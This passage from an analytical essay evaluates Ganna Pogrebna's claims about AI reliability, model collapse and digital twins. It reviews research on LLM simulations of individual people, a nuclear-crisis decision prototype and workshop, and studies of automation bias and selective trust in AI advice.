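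Lower use is not always a mistake, either. Bolis, an economist who talked to Fortune (2026), calls women's hesitancy "discernment". None of these surveys measured whether the women who avoided AI would have done better with it.

### What the models can do now

In November 2025, Pogrebna told Dawson that AI models are unsuited to precise work, don't know what they are saying, and get worse when developers train them on AI output.

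The first is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) and published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. It is hard to think of work that requires more precision, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

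Executives who want market statistics don't have a proof checker, however, and models differ widely on questions that can't be checked that way. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly, instead of admitting it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a figure of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

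These error rates apply only to the questions a model can't answer correctly. Suppose an executive asks 100 questions and the model can answer 80 of them. At a rate of 59 per cent, it also gives about 12 wrong answers that look just like the 80 right ones, compared with about one at 4 per cent. Pogrebna's advice to check that a source exists is therefore as good as it was in 2025, even with a model that can prove theorems. Her advice to use chatbots only for brainstorming is now too cautious, provided that somebody or something checks the result.

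If by "know" Pogrebna meant conscious understanding, no benchmark will settle whether the models know what they are saying. But if she meant that a model cannot tell claims it has grounds for from claims it doesn't, the low guessing rates are evidence against her, because a model has to make some such distinction to decline the right questions. Her own evidence was that image generators drew people with three hands and diagrams with repeated words, which was weak support even then for a claim about language.

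Her third statement has better research behind it. She said that people post AI output online, that it goes back into training, and that this "data inbreeding" gives worse and worse results. Researchers call the effect model collapse. If an unusual phrase appears in one text in 100, and a new model learns only from 100 texts by its predecessor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, no later model in the line can learn it. Rare things disappear first, so the output becomes more uniform, rather like the questions from her job candidates. Shumailov and colleagues observed this kind of loss in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

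But the damage depends on discarding the human data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but avoided collapse when that output was added to the original human data. Developers have no reason to delete their old data, and they can filter what they add. Pogrebna also mentioned reports that algorithms were "becoming dumber". A year later they were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so any harm from training on AI output has so far been too weak to stop them improving.

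## How does she think simulations can support human judgement?

Pogrebna wants leaders to test decisions in a simulation before making them, and to keep talking to real people as they do. In *Ganna Pogrebna on behavioural data science, machine bias*, she told Dawson she was "really passionate" about digital twins. She has recommended them to businesses, in the Harvard Business Review, and to governments with nuclear weapons, in publications for the European Leadership Network.

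### Twins and shadows

Pogrebna told Dawson that a hologram of her would be a digital shadow, because data would flow only one way, from her to the hologram. It would be a digital twin if it simulated what she would do in situations that had not happened. She also said that people often mistake a 3D model of a city for a digital twin. *Digital Twin* (2019), a review of the field, lists the same misconception.

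Engineers usually distinguish digital models, shadows and twins only by the direction in which data pass automatically. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a car as an example. A design drawing on a computer is a digital model, because no data pass automatically between it and the car. A dashboard display of the mileage is a shadow, because data pass only from the car to the display. In a twin, data also pass the other way, so a change to the digital version automatically changes the car. Twins are rare by this standard. In *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (2018), Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues found plenty of work on models and shadows but little on twins, and no common understanding of the term "digital twin".

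Pogrebna starts with the engineers' test and adds her own, which is whether the copy can simulate something new. A program that reads a wind turbine's sensors and predicts how it would cope with a storm passes her test, but engineers would call it a shadow until it can also adjust the blades. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) brings the two tests slightly closer by allowing a twin to send back recommendations as well as direct commands. Her business examples fit this looser definition best, because managers decide what to do with the results.

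### The fantasy fans

Her main example is a large media company that was deciding which kinds of content to invest in. Entertainment companies usually market by age and sex, she said, so they might make a show for men aged 20 to 30. Her team looked instead at six months of customers' behaviour and found a group the company had missed, fantasy fans aged 20 to 50. An algorithm predicted which features these people would like, and the production teams used the predictions. Her team kept testing, simulating and talking to customers. The resulting project was among the company's most successful by revenue.

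The behavioural data probably explains much of the show's success. Finding people who like the same things is customer segmentation, which companies can do without a simulation. The simulation came afterwards, when the algorithm predicted what the group would want. She didn't name the company or give figures, and we can't know from one hit show how a show planned without the simulation would have done.

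The same case may lie behind Kenny and Pogrebna's September 2024 article, *Digital Twins Can Help You Make Better Strategic Decisions*, which describes two companies that combined twins with generative AI, one to target TV content and the other to tailor messages to consumers. Kenny and Pogrebna say that small firms can now afford the technology too, and a second article, *Digital Twins Aren't Just for Big Businesses* (2024), sets out five steps using a small brewery as an example. Charles Sturt University's publicity, *‘Digital twins’ transform business according to research in the Harvard Business Review* (2024), went further, reporting Pogrebna as saying that forecasting complex change had been a "roll of the dice" but that an accurate way to do it now existed.

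She was more cautious about simulations when she spoke to Dawson. She recalled a speaker telling a large audience that transport companies would soon simulate everything and stop surveying their customers, which she thought was a very bad idea. "Never simulate 100% of your output," she said, and she wanted every simulation to start from good data on what people actually do.

### Can a simulation stand in for a customer?

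Dawson suggested to her that well-trained simulations come within 90 per cent of the original person's behaviour, and she did not question the figure. It is less impressive than it sounds. The best-known study is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they have since revised using a newer model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as if it were that person.

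The simulations matched people's real answers 69.4 per cent of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 87 per cent, and the original version of the study reported 85 per cent on this kind of scale. But predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is 75 per cent on the same scale. The simulations, which drew on two hours of interview, were therefore halfway between that baseline and people's own consistency.

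Adding survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8 per cent. But in economic games played for real money, the simulations still predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. That supports Pogrebna's preference for data on behaviour, since an interview records what people say about themselves.

Other tests are less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, while simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746 and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people and their twins averaged about 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would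 answer higher or lower. Even for the average answer, they calculate that a sample of twins was about as accurate as a sample of ten people.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to Pogrebna's business use in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors, built digital twins of 293 of them, and tested the twins on a manufacturer's real mailers, commercials and advertising claims. On five-point ratings, twins with only demographic data were wrong by about 1.1 points on average, and a full interview reduced this error to slightly over 1.0. The twins tended to reason deliberately about pictures and videos that people had reacted to instinctively. Telling a twin how the person it modelled had responded to one similar advertisement made its ratings of the next more accurate, which supports Pogrebna's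 rule.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used 12 classic behavioural effects to test whether a company could survey fewer people and use digital twins to fill in the rest. For one effect, the twins reproduced the average fairly well, but their correlation with individual people was 0.003. Across all 12, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. A prediction can reduce the number of people needed by at most roughly the square of its correlation, so even in the best case twins would save about 7 people in 100, too few to make up for a study that was 10 per cent short of its target.

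These studies mostly used language models to imitate individuals. Pogrebna's media company wanted to know what a group would watch and had six months of data on that group's behaviour, so her method may do better. But the results cast serious doubt on the claim that business leaders can now forecast accurately. They also suggest that her rule against 100 per cent simulation should be stricter, because a company could follow it while simulating 90 per cent and never checking whether the simulated answers match real ones.

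### A twin of a nuclear crisis

Nuclear decisions are harder to check because there have been so few crises. In a six-author policy brief, *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to use digital twins. The European Leadership Network and the institute Pogrebna ran at the time tested an early prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025. It simulated parts of high-level nuclear decision-making and covered cyberattacks, AI and deepfakes.

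The brief mainly proposes using twins to explore how misjudgement, technical failure or a cyberattack might escalate a crisis. Governments could also rerun past emergencies, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, with one thing changed, for example the quality of the intelligence. They could test whether their command systems would withstand an attack, and train leaders to notice their own biases. The brief says that twins cannot predict the future, but also promises "evidence-based insights that were previously unavailable". It gives no test results to support this promise.

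The shortage of past crises is as much a problem for the twin as for the statistics it is supposed to improve on. If nobody knows how often a false alarm leads to a launch, the programmers have to assume a figure, and the simulation works out its consequences. This can still help find a step nobody had thought about, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely that step is. The details also have to be right, and the brief wrongly attributes the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to a misread radar, when the warning came from satellites.

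Pogrebna and colleagues also warn that states could use twins to plan how to fight a nuclear war. This could lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons and make rivals more suspicious of each other. A government might even justify a first strike by pointing to a simulation, built on biased assumptions, that showed the enemy escalating. They recommend talks among the nuclear powers, strict verification and international oversight. But they also say that twins would hold sensitive intelligence and need protection as strong as that of the command systems. A government seems unlikely to open such a model to foreign inspectors, so talks about general rules look more realistic than verification.

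### Three rounds of the same crisis

The second publication, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), reports on a workshop where people used the prototype. The participants were strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals from Britain, the EU, North America and Australia. They spoke on condition that nobody would be quoted by name.

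Each group went through the same crisis scenario three times. In the first round, they had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added bias guardrails, which were AI-based warnings shown before the group deliberated. The warnings did not recommend a choice.

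The workshop exercise hardly fits the brief's own definition of a digital twin. The brief distinguishes twins from ordinary simulations by their live data and two-way flow of information, but the workshop used a fixed scenario, and Pogrebna and Paul describe no connection to a real command system. "Computer-assisted war game" would be a more accurate name, and would make clear that the exercise studied the players and could not show how a real crisis would unfold.

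The participants identified seven biases that matter in a nuclear crisis.

| Bias | Meaning | Possible effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimating how well one can steer events | Leaders escalate because they think they can stop in time |
| Inherent bad faith | Assuming that the adversary is always deceitful | They dismiss a sincere offer of talks as a trick |
| Peaceful defensive images | Seeing one's own moves as defensive and the same moves by others as aggressive | Both sides escalate while believing they are being careful |
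| Perceptual biases | Filling gaps in unclear information with what one expects | An incomplete satellite image looks like preparation for an attack |
| Interpersonal biases | Deferring to senior people or to the group | Nobody challenges a doubtful interpretation |
| Overconfidence | Trusting one's own judgement or systems too much | Leaders underestimate the enemy or miss a faulty warning |
| Worst-case thinking | Giving priority to an unlikely catastrophe | They strike early because of an ambiguous signal |

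Pogrebna and Paul say the list gives "empirical reinforcement" to existing theory. That is generous, because experts who know the theory are likely to name the biases it contains. Several of the biases came up in discussion before anyone had used the simulation. Worst-case thinking is also debatable as a bias. Participants called it a rational strategy, and preparing for an unlikely disaster often is rational. In a nuclear crisis, however, reacting to a false alarm can cause the disaster the leader wants to prevent, so considering only one of the two dangers is a mistake.

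### Trusting the machine when it agrees

The report calls AI a "bias modulator", meaning it can strengthen or weaken a bias. A precise-looking forecast may make leaders overconfident, while a range of scenarios may expose an assumption they hadn't noticed. Participants said they welcomed the AI's output when it fitted their expectations and tended to set it aside when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one of them said. They thought people who were unsure of themselves might instead rely too heavily on the system.

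Some of this selectivity is reasonable. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that no attack is under way, and a warning system is right 70 per cent of the time, with errors independent of hers. If the system reports no attack, she should become 90 per cent sure. If it reports an attack, she should drop to 63 per cent, and so still think there is probably no attack. She goes wrong if she moves up to 90 after a report of no attack but stays at 80 after a warning. After enough evenly split reports, she would be nearly certain that there was no attack, when she should still be only 80 per cent sure.

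Some controlled experiments also find selective trust. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023, none of which found automation bias. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, but whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made officials more careful.

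In a 2024 study by Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan, psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations about patients more when these agreed with their own judgement, which is close to what the workshop participants described. In 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check, and those sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it. So people do seem to trust AI selectively, but the Dutch results suggest that this selectivity is partly a habit people have with any adviser, and that a public scandal may weaken it.

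In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If training works the same way, a short introduction to AI could make a leader more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would. The participants were members of the public, not officials, but in an earlier comparison, West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did.

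### Did the guardrails help?

Pogrebna and Paul asked participants whether the guardrails had affected the quality of their decisions, how their group worked or the risks they saw. They do not report the answers, how many people or groups took part, how many groups escalated in each round, or how often anyone followed the AI. The statement that the workshop "showed" trust to be selective therefore depends on what participants said about themselves, and often on what they thought real leaders might do.

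The workshop could not test whether guardrails work, because every group had them last, after playing the same crisis twice and discussing bias at length. A calmer third round could be due to the warnings, to practice, or to knowing what the organisers hoped to see, and numbers alone would not have shown which. The workshop was still good for collecting ideas, and Pogrebna and Paul call it a beginning.

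The resulting design principles are sensible but general. Decision-making should expose bias instead of hiding it, and organisations should make it easy to express doubt. The tools should show how they reach their results, make people state their assumptions, and show them how events could have gone differently. A warning before discussion is an easy first step, but it may lead a group to doubt a correct judgement.

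A better test would randomly assign guardrails to half the groups and use a new scenario each time. The organisers would decide in advance whether the attack in each scenario was real, then count the false alarms that groups acted on and the real attacks they missed. If groups with guardrails acted on fewer false alarms but missed more real attacks, the guardrails would have made people more cautious without improving their judgement.
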